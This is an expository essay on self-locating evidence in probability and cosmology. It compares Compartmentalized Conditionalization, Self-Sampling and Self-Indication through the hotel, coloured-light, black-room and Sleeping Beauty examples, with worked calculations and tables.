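Someone who sees a red wall can state the evidence as "I see red" or as "someone sees red". The first is self-locating evidence. The second is a weaker, qualitative proposition that follows from the first. Anyone using Bayes' theorem to judge which possible world is actual has to choose one of the two, and the choice can change the result. For the observer with chest pain, credence in U2 either stayed at 2/3 or fell to 1/2, depending on which statement was used.

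Some philosophers hold that only qualitative evidence bears on qualitative hypotheses. If they are right, your own situation is evidence about which world is actual only because it shows that somebody is in such a situation. In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) credit the name of this view, the "relevance-limiting thesis", to Titelbaum and list the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Meacham among its defenders. Compartmentalized Conditionalization applies the thesis by keeping every world with at least one live centre at its prior weight. The thesis is attractive to physicists because "someone sees red" has a third-person probability, which a theory supplies by itself, so a physicist could compare theories without deciding how to divide belief among the places she might be.

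### A hotel and three coloured lights

Dorr and Arntzenius think an everyday case refutes the thesis. You and 20 friends have booked every room in a 21-room hotel. You can't remember whether you read that 20 of the rooms are red or that only one is, and you think these equally likely. Everyone picks a room at random, and yours is red. Since the hotel is full, someone was bound to get a red room in either case, so "someone is in a red room" leaves your credence that the hotel is mostly red at 1/2. "I am in a red room" has probability 20/21 if there are 20 red rooms and 1/21 if there is one, so it raises that credence to 20/21. Dorr and Arntzenius find it obvious that you should reason from "I am in a red room", and point out that you would do so if you thought you were the only guest.

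The thesis agrees with them about the lone guest, because then "someone" can only be you. But with two guests, the chance that at least one gets a red room is 1 if 20 rooms are red and 2/21 if only one is. Given that "someone is in a red room", the probability that the hotel is mostly red is then 21/23, or 0.91. With ten guests it is 21/31, or 0.68, and with 21 it is 1/2. Your credence that the hotel is mostly red would therefore fall with each additional guest, even though the guests have no effect on the paint.

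In a case that Isaacs and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Ruth Weintraub, there are three people however a fair coin lands. If it lands heads, one of them sees a red light and two see green; if it lands tails, two see red and one sees green. Each person is twice as likely to see red after tails as after heads, so someone who sees red should apparently favour tails by 2:1. But somebody sees red either way, so "someone sees red" leaves the odds at 1:1. In a hundred tosses with fifty heads, people would see red 50 times after heads and 100 times after tails. In Weintraub's own version, one person sees three lights at different times and forgets each one, so the problem also arises for a person's place in time.

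### Conditioning on everything you remember

A defender of the thesis can reply that anyone in a red room has more qualitative evidence than "someone is in a red room", including how the light falls on the wall, what they can hear and what they remember. Suppose each person in a red room has a tiny probability ε of having exactly these experiences. Then the probability that someone in a red room has them is about 20ε if there are 20 red rooms and ε if there is one. The odds are 20:1, as in the self-locating calculation, and the same reasoning gives 2:1 for the lights.

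In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal made this reply into a general method. He advises conditioning on the fact that someone in the universe has your entire set of memories, but not on the fact that they are yours. He thinks you lose nothing by leaving this out, because your memories normally pick you out uniquely.

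In Neal's illustration, you are one of *N* subjects in an experiment, where *N* is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that someone recorded this sequence, each value *n* gets a weight of 1 − (7/8)^*n*, and its probability rises from 0.0093 for one subject to 0.0690 for twenty. Neal thinks this is wrong, partly because you had to record some sequence, and the particular one should tell you nothing about *N*. If you also include your age, hair colour, school and opinion of rice pudding, the probability that one of *n* subjects fits the whole description is about *n* × ε/8. The factor ε/8 cancels, which leaves

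P(*N* = *n* | all you remember) = *n*/210.

This ranges from 0.0048 to 0.0952. You get the same answer from the evidence "I was recruited and recorded this sequence" if the experimenters draw their subjects from a fixed pool of people, because you are then twice as likely to be among 20 recruits as among 10.

Dorr and Arntzenius object that the method makes irrelevant details count. Ordinarily we can ignore a detail if, given the rest of our evidence, it is equally probable on each hypothesis. The pattern of light on the wall meets this condition if the evidence is "I see this pattern", but not if it is "someone sees this pattern", because that becomes more probable as the number of people grows.

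An example from Isaacs and colleagues shows what can go wrong when only some of the details go in. There is an even chance that one person is in a black room and that two people are in separate black rooms. Each person tosses a fair coin and looks at it. Before the toss, someone who conditions on "someone is in a black room" gives 1/2 to being alone. If her coin lands heads, she conditions on "someone sees heads", which has probability 1/2 with one person and 3/4 with two, so her credence in being alone drops to

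(1/2) / (1/2 + 3/4) = 2/5.

Tails has the same effect, so she knows before tossing that her credence will drop. It is 4/11 after a second toss and approaches 1/3 with further tosses. Neal's method avoids this drift because her memories contain so much detail that her credence is 1/3 from the start.

The method needs ε to be so small that nobody else is likely to share your memories. Neal calculates that if each of the roughly 10^11 neurons in a brain stores one bit, there are about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. He estimates that about 10^42 observers would ever live in the observable universe, even if every star had an inhabited planet. A duplicate of you would therefore become likely only if the universe were about 10^29,999,999,958 times larger than the part we can observe. Neal sets universes of that size aside for most of his argument.

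### When every observation happens somewhere

Other defenders of qualitative evidence apply it to universes of any size. Hartle and Srednicki do this in the 2007 paper that introduced the selection fallacy. Their model is the universe of red and blue cycles, here with a probability *p* that any given cycle contains an observing system, and the rival theories are again that all *N* cycles are red and that only some are. We observe red, and they take this datum to be that there is at least one red cycle with an observing system in it. A red cycle lacks one with probability 1 − *p*, so a theory with *N*_R red cycles gives the datum the probability

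P(data | theory) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*_R.

If *p* is much smaller than 1/*N*, this is close to *p* × *N*_R, so the datum favours theories roughly in proportion to their number of red cycles. As *N*_R grows, (1 − *p*)^*N*_R approaches zero, and the datum becomes practically certain on both theories. The table shows the effect with *p* = 0.01, equal priors, and a some-red theory on which one cycle in a hundred is red.

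| Cycles | Red cycles on the some-red theory | Likelihood, all red | Likelihood, some red | Credence in all red | Credence in all red from "I see red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.634 | 0.010 | 0.984 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.096 | 0.913 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.000 | 0.634 | 0.612 | 0.990 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.990 |

The last column treats us as equally likely to be in any occupied cycle. "I see red" then has probability 1 on the all-red theory and 1/100 on the other, however many cycles there are. Hartle and Srednicki accept the result in the second-to-last column. They conclude that our data cannot distinguish between cosmological models in which those data are certain to exist somewhere, however many copies each model predicts. They call this important because inflationary theories can be expected to produce every conceivable situation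 in large numbers.

The mathematician Martin Barlow argues in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) that the formula is simply mistaken, because it confuses "we exist and observe red" with "there is a cycle in which an observer exists and sees red". When we learn the first we also learn the second, but Bayes' theorem requires us to condition on all we have learned, and conditioning only on the weaker event can give a very different answer. With one red cycle in a thousand and *p* close to 1, Hartle and Srednicki's formula leaves the some-red theory with a probability of about 1/2, whereas Barlow's corrected calculation gives it 1/1001.

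Hartle and Srednicki state their datum in the weaker form on purpose, so "confuses" is a little unfair. In their view, "we" means a physical system described in the language of the theory, and there is no further fact to learn about which copy is us. Lewis's two gods are a problem for this view because they know every such description and still lack some knowledge. A defender has to say that the knowledge the gods lack could never be evidence about which world is actual, but the hotel and lights examples suggest that it can be.

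In *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007), Bousso, Freivogel and Yang object that this reasoning would end experimental science. They give the example of a physicist who builds a second laboratory and thereby makes the results from both less conclusive. Suppose a certain reading has probability 0.9 on one theory and 0.1 on another. With a single laboratory, the reading favours the first theory by 9:1. With two laboratories, "some laboratory got this reading" has probabilities 0.99 and 0.19, and the odds fall to about 5:1. With ten they are about 1.5:1. Hartle and Srednicki can answer that their data include every record that humanity has, so two laboratories on Earth would pool their results and lose nothing. That answer doesn't cover laboratories in regions too distant for us ever to exchange results, and a very large universe may contain many of them.

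Dorr and Arntzenius raise the same difficulty with a case they call Measuring a Parameter. Two theories both imply that the universe has a vast but finite population. One puts a cosmological parameter at 34.31 and the other at 34.59. Many observers perform a fairly reliable experiment to measure it. About 1/20 of them get the result 34.31 if the first theory is true, and about 1/1000 do if the second is. You perform the experiment and get 34.31. If your evidence is that you got this result, it favours the first theory by a factor of 50, which raises a credence of 1/2 to 50/51. (The penultimate version of the paper has "twenty times", but 1/20 divided by 1/1000 is 50.) If your evidence is only that someone got this result along with all your other experiences, and the populations are large enough, both theories make it nearly certain. The evidence then favours neither, and measurement can't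 distinguish between theories with large populations.

Neal's method gives the right answer here only if the population is too small for duplicates. Dorr and Arntzenius call it patently unreasonable to ignore the possibility that it is larger. Neal urges caution for two reasons. Thought experiments with fantastic assumptions often go wrong because people keep reasoning from premises that those assumptions contradict. And if everything is bound to happen somewhere, it is hard to see why we should strive for a good outcome here. Neither reason bears on how large the universe is. He allows that the universe may be infinite, but says that earlier arguments about these puzzles would then need rethinking. A method for comparing cosmological theories can hardly exclude very large universes, since, as Azhar and colleagues note, the theories cosmologists now favour allow the observable universe to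 be a small part of something much larger.

Someone could try to rule out duplicates in a population of any size by making the evidence even more specific, for example by including the exact value of some continuous quantity in their brain. The probability that anyone else shares that value could be zero, even in an infinite population. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that this greatly exaggerates what people can know, since nobody's beliefs track a continuous quantity exactly.

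### Why detailed evidence favours large universes

Detail also causes the opposite problem. Isaacs and colleagues illustrate it with Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library containing every possible 410-page book in a certain format and alphabet. Suppose there is either one universe or a multiverse of 10^100 independent universes, all limited in size and duration, and the multiverse has a prior probability of one in a million. You read one of the library's many books that look like random strings of letters. Your qualitative evidence is that someone reads a book with exactly this text.

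There are well over 10^4000 such books, and fewer than 10^150 distinct ones could fit into a single universe, so this evidence is extraordinarily improbable if there is only one universe. It is also very improbable in the multiverse, but nearly 10^100 times more probable than in a single universe. The prior odds of about 10^−6 therefore become about 10^94, and the probability of the multiverse rises from one in a million to 99.99…%, with 94 nines. Reading a meaningful book, such as a history of the Napoleonic wars, has much the same effect as reading gibberish, since its exact wording is also very improbable in any one universe.

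If *p* is the probability that a single universe contains something that fits the evidence, then the evidence raises the odds of a multiverse of *n* universes by a factor of

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / *p*.

The numerator is Hartle and Srednicki's formula again. When *n* × *p* is far below 1, the factor is close to *n*, so a theory gains in proportion to the number of universes it contains. When *n* × *p* is far above 1, a match is nearly certain and the factor levels off at 1/*p*, so qualitative evidence no longer favours the larger among such theories. Dorr and Arntzenius fear that the two effects together would leave us with a paralysing scepticism, because our everyday experience would push our credence towards enormous universes and we could not then find out by experiment which of them we live in.

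No ordinary observation could count against a multiverse. You can learn by looking that there are brown horses, but not that there are no blue horses anywhere. Isaacs and colleagues call a proposition "local" if it remains true whenever we add more universes to a world and leave the original contents unchanged. "There are blue horses" is local, but its negation is not. On their assumptions, every local proposition that is neither certain nor impossible in a single universe is more probable in a multiverse. They find this confirmation of a multiverse unsettling and think self-locating evidence is the most plausible hope of escaping it, though they don't think it's obvious that such evidence will help.

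Neal's method has the same consequence. He acknowledges that it favours an infinite universe over one a few billion light years across, by a very large but finite factor, because the advantage stops growing once a duplicate of you is nearly certain to exist. He defends favouring the theory with more observers when two theories agree about the size of the universe and differ only about the density of observers. When the theories disagree about size, he thinks we can't draw any clear conclusion.

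### An argument that self-locating evidence is unnecessary

In *No, You Don't Need Self-Locating Evidence*, the pseudonymous blogger apeinthecoat102771 rejects the distinction between the two kinds of evidence. The blogger defines probability using an experiment that could be repeated indefinitely. A statement has a probability only if it is definitely true or definitely false in every trial, and its probability is the share of trials in which it is true. Suppose you know that one clone of you is in California and another is in Paris, and you can't tell which you are. The blogger gives each answer a probability of 1/2, as for the two results of a fair coin toss.

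The blogger sees a problem when someone has the same experience more than once in a single trial and forgets it in between. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a woman wakes on Monday if a fair coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, with her memory of Monday erased. In a tails trial, "Today is Monday" is true at one awakening and false at the other, so the blogger denies that it has a probability. She wakes in every trial, so on this view waking rules nothing out and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

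This approach gives the answers that Dorr and Arntzenius want in the hotel, because you are the same guest in every trial and "my room is red" is either true or false each time. It also gives odds of 2:1 for three people and three lights. But in Weintraub's version, with one forgetful person and three lights, "the light is red now" has no fixed truth value within a trial. Her only remaining evidence is that she sees red at least once, which was certain, so the odds stay at 1:1. Yet the case for favouring tails looks equally good in both versions. The clones raise a similar problem. Both exist in the same trial, so "I am in Paris" is true for one and false for the other, just as "today is Monday" is true on one day and false on the next.

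The blogger's main example comes from Vincent Conitzer. Someone wakes on two successive days and, on the second, doesn't remember the first. Each day she sees the result of a fresh coin toss. She has just seen heads. Conitzer says the probability that the two coins landed differently is 1/2. The blogger says it is 2/3, because seeing heads rules out two tails and leaves three equally likely outcomes: two heads, heads then tails, and tails then heads. The blogger compares this to a well-known puzzle about a family with two children, at least one of whom is a boy, where the chance that both are boys is 1/3.

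Conitzer objects that Beauty would also reach 2/3 after seeing tails, so she could predict the change before looking. The blogger replies that she learns something new either way. That is true, but in a trial with one head and one tail she sees heads on one day and tails on the other, so the two pieces of evidence overlap, as "someone sees red" and "someone sees blue" do in Hartle and Srednicki's model. The answer to the puzzle about the children also depends on how you learned about the boy. If a parent confirms having at least one boy, the chance of two boys is 1/3, but if you meet one of the two children at random and it is a boy, the chance is 1/2. Beauty's position looks more like the second case, since she sees one day's coin and is told nothing about the pair. The blogger could answer, as Hartle and Srednicki would, that her day was not picked at random.

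That answer doesn't explain what happens when we add an irrelevant detail. Suppose she also sees one of ten pictures each day, chosen at random, and today's is a boat. The evidence is now that on at least one day she sees heads and a boat. This has probability 0.19 if both coins landed heads and 0.1 in each of the two mixed cases, so the probability of two heads is 0.19/0.39, or about 0.49, where it was 1/3 without the pictures. Any other picture would have the same effect, even though the pictures have nothing to do with the coins. With enough detail, the probability approaches 1/2, which is Conitzer's answer and also the one Neal's method gives.

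A reader of the post raised a simpler objection. When Beauty wakes, a bookie could offer her a bet on whether today is Monday, and the bet would have a definite winner. She needs some way to decide what odds to accept, even if "today is Monday" is not one of the outcomes of a repeated experiment.

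## Three rules for combining the two uncertainties

Once you have settled what your evidence is, you need a procedure for turning the prior probability of each possible world into a credence for each centre, or place you might be. Isaacs and colleagues compare three. In each, you sort the centres into live ones, which fit all your present evidence, and dead ones, which don't. If you can see that you are in a black room, every centre in a white room is dead. You then give each centre a weight, set the dead centres to zero, and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to one. The procedures differ only in the starting weights.

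Under Compartmentalized Conditionalization, you divide each world's prior equally among its live centres. Under Self-Sampling, you divide it equally among all the world's centres, so the world loses the dead centres' shares when you set them to zero. Under Self-Indication, every centre starts with the full prior of its world.

Adding up the live centres in a world gives the effect on the world as a whole. You multiply its prior by a number, the confirmation factor, and renormalize:

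P(world | evidence) = P(world) × factor(world) / [sum of P × factor over all worlds].

| Rule | Starting weight of a live centre in a world with prior *p* | Confirmation factor of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | *p* / number of live centres | 1 if any centre is live, otherwise 0 |
| Self-Sampling | *p* / number of all centres | live centres / all centres |
| Self-Indication | *p* | number of live centres |

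The names "Self-Sampling" and "Self-Indication" come from Bostrom, who used them for looser principles. Many authors, including Neal, treat Self-Indication as a supplement to Self-Sampling. They weight each world by the number of observers in it, then apply Self-Sampling. Together, the two steps multiply a world's prior by (all centres) × (live centres / all centres), which equals the number of live centres. This is the rule in the bottom row.

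### Black rooms and white rooms

Isaacs and colleagues illustrate the rules with three worlds, each with a prior of 1/3. World 1 contains one person, in a black room. World 2 contains one person, in a white room. World 3 contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room and know nothing else about your position.

| Rule | Weight of world 1 | Weight of world 2 | Weight of world 3 | Credence in world 1 | Credence in world 3 |
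|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Self-Sampling | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Self-Indication | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In every row you split the credence in world 3 equally between its two black rooms. The number of white rooms in world 3 affects only the Self-Sampling row. If world 3 had 98 white rooms instead of one, 2/100 of its centres would be live, and your credence in world 1 would rise from 3/5 to 0.98.

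### What your position tells you about the world

The rules also respond differently to new evidence. In the example of Ada, Ben and Cal, U2 has a prior of 2/3 and contains two of the three observers. The chest pain rules out being Cal.

| Rule | Credence in U2 before the pain | Credence in U2 after the pain |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Self-Sampling | 2/3 | 1/2 |
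| Self-Indication | 4/5 | 2/3 |

Under Compartmentalized Conditionalization, information about your position changes your credence in a world only if it rules out everyone you could be there. Under Self-Sampling, the extra person you could be in U2 doesn't raise your credence in U2, but finding out that you are not Cal lowers it. Under Self-Indication, the extra person raises your credence in U2, and that increase is canceled when the pain rules out Cal.

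Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, finds the same pattern in three answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Using Compartmentalized Conditionalization, he argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and stay at 1/2 if she then learns that it is Monday. Lewis's answer is 1/2 and then 2/3, and Elga's is 1/3 and then 1/2. If we count only Beauty's awakenings as centres, Self-Sampling gives Lewis's numbers and Self-Indication gives Elga's.

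### Reasons for each rule

The case for Compartmentalized Conditionalization starts from the idea that a change in your position within a world should not change your beliefs about which world you are in. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, imagines a woman alone at home, watching a film she has seen a hundred times. She can predict every experience she will have, so as the film runs she learns only that time has passed. It seems wrong for her to revise her other beliefs. Titelbaum explains this intuition but argues against generalizing it, using Sleeping Beauty as a counterexample. He thinks she should lower her credence in heads when she wakes.

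Meacham defends Compartmentalized Conditionalization with an example about time. At 9:00, a woman watching an accurate clock thinks worlds A and B equally likely, and each contains one centre that she could be. At 9:01, two new centres have replaced those. If her ur-prior covers centres and nothing constrains it, the new centres can have any probabilities, and her credence in A might jump to 0.9 just because a minute has passed. Compartmentalized Conditionalization keeps it at 1/2, because the prior of a world never changes. The other two rules in the table also keep it at 1/2, because they fix the weight of every centre by a formula, so the example shows an advantage only over an unconstrained prior.

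The usual motive for Self-Sampling is that you should not change your beliefs about a coin merely because you exist, or because you woke up when you were sure to. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) states the rule in two parts. You use ordinary probabilities for the worlds, and within each world you reason as if someone had picked you at random from the observers there. Your position can then be evidence about the world, as it should be in the coloured lights case. There, one person in three sees red after heads and two in three after tails, so someone who sees red gets odds of 2:1 for tails. Self-Indication gives the same odds. The two rules always agree when every world has the same number of centres, because dividing every world's weight by the same number doesn't change the probabilities after renormalizing.

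Self-Sampling also avoids the conclusion that reading any book is evidence for an enormous multiverse. A multiverse of 10^100 universes is far more likely than a single universe to contain someone reading exactly this text, but it also contains far more people reading something else. If every universe is sure to contain people, the expected share of people reading this text is the same for one universe as for 10^100, so a prior of one in a million for the multiverse does not change. Self-Indication instead multiplies the odds of the multiverse by 10^100.

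Isaacs and colleagues still see some sense in Self-Indication. Loosely, the more people there are, the more likely you are to be one of them, so your existence is evidence that there are many people. They are unhappy with this conclusion, but they don't think that is a decisive reason to reject Self-Indication.

### Brains in vats

Meacham's objection to Elga's answer applies equally to Self-Indication. Suppose you give one chance in a million to a world where a factory makes a new brain in a vat every second, and each brain's state of mind matches yours exactly from then on. Under Self-Indication, the odds of that world grow with the number of brains. Your credence in it should reach about 50% after a million seconds, which is less than twelve days, and about 97% after a year. You would then also have to believe that you were almost certainly one of the brains, though you had noticed nothing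 unusual all year. The Presumptuous Philosopher relies on the same preference for worlds with more observers to settle a dispute between physicists by counting the observers in each theory.

Meacham argues against Lewis's answer by imagining an enemy who reliably carries out her threats. She tells you that during the night she will create many brains that match you and then destroy them. Say she promises 999 brains and you are 99% sure she will do it. If she kept her word, you are the only live centre left in the morning. If you count yourself and each brain as one centre, Self-Sampling multiplies the weight of the world where she did so by 1/1000, and your credence that she carried out the threat drops from 99% to about 9%.

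### An irrelevant coin toss

The corresponding problem for Compartmentalized Conditionalization is that the coin toss changed a woman's opinion about whether she was alone or one of two people in separate black rooms. The table shows the results of all three rules in her case when she sees heads.

| Possible worlds | Prior | Factor, Compartmentalized Conditionalization | Factor, Self-Sampling | Factor, Self-Indication |
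|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, heads | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two people, both heads | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two people, one heads and one tails | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Nobody sees heads | 3/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Credence in being alone, before the toss** | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **Credence in being alone, after heads** | | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Only Compartmentalized Conditionalization produces a change. Seeing heads rules out half of the one-person possibilities but only a quarter of the two-person possibilities, because with two people there is a good chance that somebody sees heads. More generally, if each person independently has probability *q* of observing what she observes, her credence in being alone is

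*q* / (*q* + 1 − (1 − *q*)^2) = 1 / (3 − *q*).

With no tosses, *q* is 1 and the credence is 1/2, the value under Self-Sampling. After ten tosses, the credence is within a thousandth of 1/3, the value under Self-Indication.

Meacham admits that his rule has this consequence. In his version of Sleeping Beauty, if the coin lands tails, she wakes in a black room on Monday and a white room on Tuesday. If it lands heads, she wakes only once, and a second coin picks the room's colour. Whichever colour she sees, her credence in tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3. He extends the idea to a world where scientists make *n* brains, one for each of the *n* experiences you might have in the next second. Whatever you experience is consistent with that world but rules out most of the ordinary ones. If *n* is 1,000, the experiences are equally likely, and your credence in the scientists' world starts at one in a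 million, it rises to about one in a thousand a second later.

He replies that the example depends on an artificial choice of worlds. People like us have no special reason to consider worlds arranged to contain every experience we might have, and if we considered strange worlds of all sorts, our experience would rule out many of them too. That is a fair answer for daily life but a weak one in cosmology, because cosmologists take seriously universes large enough to contain every experience without any scientists arranging it. Isaacs and colleagues report that Compartmentalized Conditionalization has few defenders in physics or philosophy.

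### When at most one centre is live

The drift towards 1/3 occurs because, after many tosses, two people will almost never have the same record, so hardly any world contains more than one live centre. When every world contains either one live centre or none, the number of live centres equals the factor under Compartmentalized Conditionalization. Self-Indication and Compartmentalized Conditionalization then give exactly the same credences, and both amount to ordinary conditionalization on the proposition that someone is in precisely this situation. For the same reason, Neal's method of conditioning on all one's memories agrees with Self-Indication unless the universe is big enough to contain duplicates.

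Titelbaum accepts Compartmentalized Conditionalization only under this restriction, which Isaacs and colleagues express as the condition that each world has at most one live centre, whatever your evidence turns out to be. He deals with other cases by finding a similar case that meets the condition. Suppose someone paints a number on the wall of each black room. If there are two rooms, one is marked "1" and the other "2", and if there is only one, a fair coin decides its number. Now nobody else shares your evidence. If you see "1", the probability that someone is in a room with that number is 1/2 if there is one person and 1 if there are two, so your credence in being alone is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. If the numbers are irrelevant, your credence should also have been 1/3 before you saw them, which is the answer Self-Indication gives.

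A defender of Self-Sampling can agree that the numbers are irrelevant and still reject the result. On average, half of the people in both the one-room and the two-room worlds see "1", so the credence in being alone stays at 1/2 throughout. The restriction doesn't make Self-Sampling agree with the result, because the factor for a world with one live centre is 1 divided by the total number of centres in that world.

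The difference between the rules can be large enough that Self-Sampling conflicts with known chances. Suppose that each of four numbered rooms contains a person if its own fair coin landed heads, and you wake in room 3 and can read the number. Under Self-Indication or Compartmentalized Conditionalization, you discard the worlds where room 3 is empty and keep the relative weights of the rest. Each of the other rooms still has a 1/2 chance of being occupied, and the expected number of people rises from 2 to 2.5 because you know room 3 is occupied. Under Self-Sampling, you also divide the weight of each world by the number of people in it. The expected number is then about 2.13, and you should give each of the other rooms only a 38% chance of being occupied, even though its coin was fair. The effect is negligible if every world also contains the same billions of bystanders, as in daily life.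 It becomes large again when the worlds differ enormously in population, as in the Doomsday argument, which uses your early place in human history to predict that history will be short.

### Three priors

Isaacs and colleagues show that each rule can be rewritten as ordinary conditionalization on an ur-prior that covers centres, so the rules need not be seen as rival ways of learning from evidence. To do this, they add to every world the possibility that you are nobody in it. The table gives the probability of each possibility in two of the worlds from the black and white rooms, in each case assuming that the world is actual.

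| Rule | World 1: in the black room | World 1: not anybody | World 3: in each black room | World 3: in the white room | World 3: not anybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Self-Sampling | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Self-Indication | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Conditionalizing on "I am in a black room" gives the credences worked out earlier. For Self-Indication, the probability is 1/3 in world 1 and 2/3 in world 3, so the odds are 1:2. (For Compartmentalized Conditionalization, the translation isn't always possible, but it works whenever the evidence sorts centres into types that don't overlap.)

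The priors differ in the probability they give to your being someone in a given world. Under Self-Sampling, you are certain to be someone in any world that has people. Under Self-Indication, the probability is proportional to the number of people. Under Compartmentalized Conditionalization, it is proportional to the number of different kinds of evidence that people in the world have, which explains the drift in the coin example, since two people can see both heads and tails but one person can see only one.

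Self-Indication therefore treats existing like being recruited for an experiment. If the experimenters pick one person from a pool of three in world 1 and all three in world 3, anyone in the pool has the probabilities in the bottom row, and someone who is recruited should favour world 3. But in an ordinary experiment, the people left out also exist and can learn that they weren't picked. As far as anyone knows, the universe's population was not drawn from a pool of candidates. Isaacs and colleagues concede that no objective chance fixes the probability that you are not anybody, and that it is somewhat mysterious how even to think about that probability.

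## When chance sets the number of observers, and when rival theories do

Suppose cosmologists accept a theory on which a random process early in the universe's history made it either small or enormous, each with probability 1/2. Now suppose instead that they find two rival theories equally plausible, one on which the universe has to be small and another on which it has to be enormous. A table of worlds and centres looks the same in both cases, with 1/2 at the top of each column. But in the first case the 1/2 is an objective chance, and under the Principal Principle, if you know the chance of an outcome, your credence in it should normally equal that chance. In the second case, the 1/2 only expresses how plausible the theories seem. Self-Sampling and Self-Indication, as stated so far, do not depend on this difference, but some physicists and philosophers think it settles whether you should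 favour the universe with more observers.

### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, chance sets the number of awakenings. Experimenters toss a fair coin after Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday. She wakes on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, she wakes again on Tuesday with no memory of the first awakening. When she wakes, she could be in any of three positions: heads and Monday (HM), tails and Monday (TM), or tails and Tuesday (TT). How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

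Elga argued in 2000 that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so TM and TT deserve equal credence. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, so HM and TM deserve equal credence too. Elga defended the claim about Monday by pointing out that Beauty wakes on Monday either way, so the experimenters can wait until Monday night to toss the coin. If she knows that it is Monday, she is then considering a fair coin that has not been tossed yet. All three credences are equal, so each is 1/3.

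Lewis replied that Beauty should still have a credence of 1/2 in heads on waking. She was sure on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking teaches her nothing about the coin. This puts 1/2 on HM and 1/4 on each of TM and TT. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. Lewis accepted this. The Principal Principle makes an exception for people with inadmissible evidence, such as someone who has already seen the coin land, and he thought "it is Monday" was inadmissible. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, finds this hard to justify independently, because Beauty's evidence once she knows the day is very like her evidence on Sunday night, when everyone agrees that she should follow the chance.

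"Double halfers" such as Meacham avoid Lewis's odd forecast by keeping heads at 1/2 throughout, but Beauty then can't conditionalize when she learns that it is Monday. To keep tails at 1/2, she has to move all of the 1/4 she had on TT to TM and none to HM.

Bradley (2012), in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, defends a credence of 1/2 in heads on waking by comparing Beauty's situation to drawing a ball from an urn. Suppose the urn holds one small ball after heads, and a small ball and a large one after tails. Someone shakes the urn until a ball drops out through a hole too narrow for the large one. A small ball appears whichever way the coin landed, so it is no evidence about the coin. Bradley treats Beauty's waking the same way, since she can only observe days on which she is awake and there is sure to be at least one. The comparison is incomplete because one ball drops out in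 either case, whereas Beauty makes two observations after tails (and would place two bets). The dispute between thirders and halfers is over whether the extra observation matters.

### Extra days and extra outcomes

*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) separates several experiments that people tend to confuse when they discuss Sleeping Beauty. Each has a Short run, in which Beauty wakes only on Monday, and a Long run, in which she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of the first awakening.

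| Variant | What the experimenters do | Credence in Short on waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-A | Carry out a Short run, then a Long run | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| SB-B | Carry out only one run, which they pick by an unknown deterministic process | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SB-C | As in SB-B, but the Long run has an awakening on just one of the two days, which they also pick by an unknown process | 1/2 | 2/3 |

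In SB-A, Beauty knows everything about the world except her place in it. Three awakenings occur, one of them in the Short run, so counting gives a probability of 1/3 that she is in the Short run. In SB-C, every possible world contains exactly one awakening, and Long covers two physical outcomes. The participant's waking on Monday was certain under Short and had a probability of 1/2 under Long, so it is ordinary evidence that favours Short by 2:1.

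SB-B has a Long run with two awakenings, as in SB-A, and a choice between hypotheses, as in SB-C. But Lacki argues that we can't count awakenings across the two hypotheses, because only one run takes place. The Long hypothesis also covers only one physical outcome, because it implies that Beauty wakes on both days. Since a Monday awakening is certain either way, Lacki thinks that the news about Monday should not make Short more likely. This depends on reading the news as the qualitative fact that the participant woke on Monday. If Beauty conditionalizes on "I am awake and it is Monday", her credence in Short rises to 2/3, as in Lewis's analysis.

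Lacki applies the distinction to the question of whether fish are conscious. Suppose there are eight billion people and a hundred times as many fish. Someone might argue that fish probably aren't conscious, because if they were, we would probably have been fish. That inference would be fair if the theory that fish are conscious implied a total of eight billion conscious beings, about eighty million of them human. Then discovering that a given conscious being is human would be surprising in the way that Monday is surprising in SB-C. But the theory implies eight billion conscious people in addition to the fish, the same number of people as there would be if fish weren't conscious.

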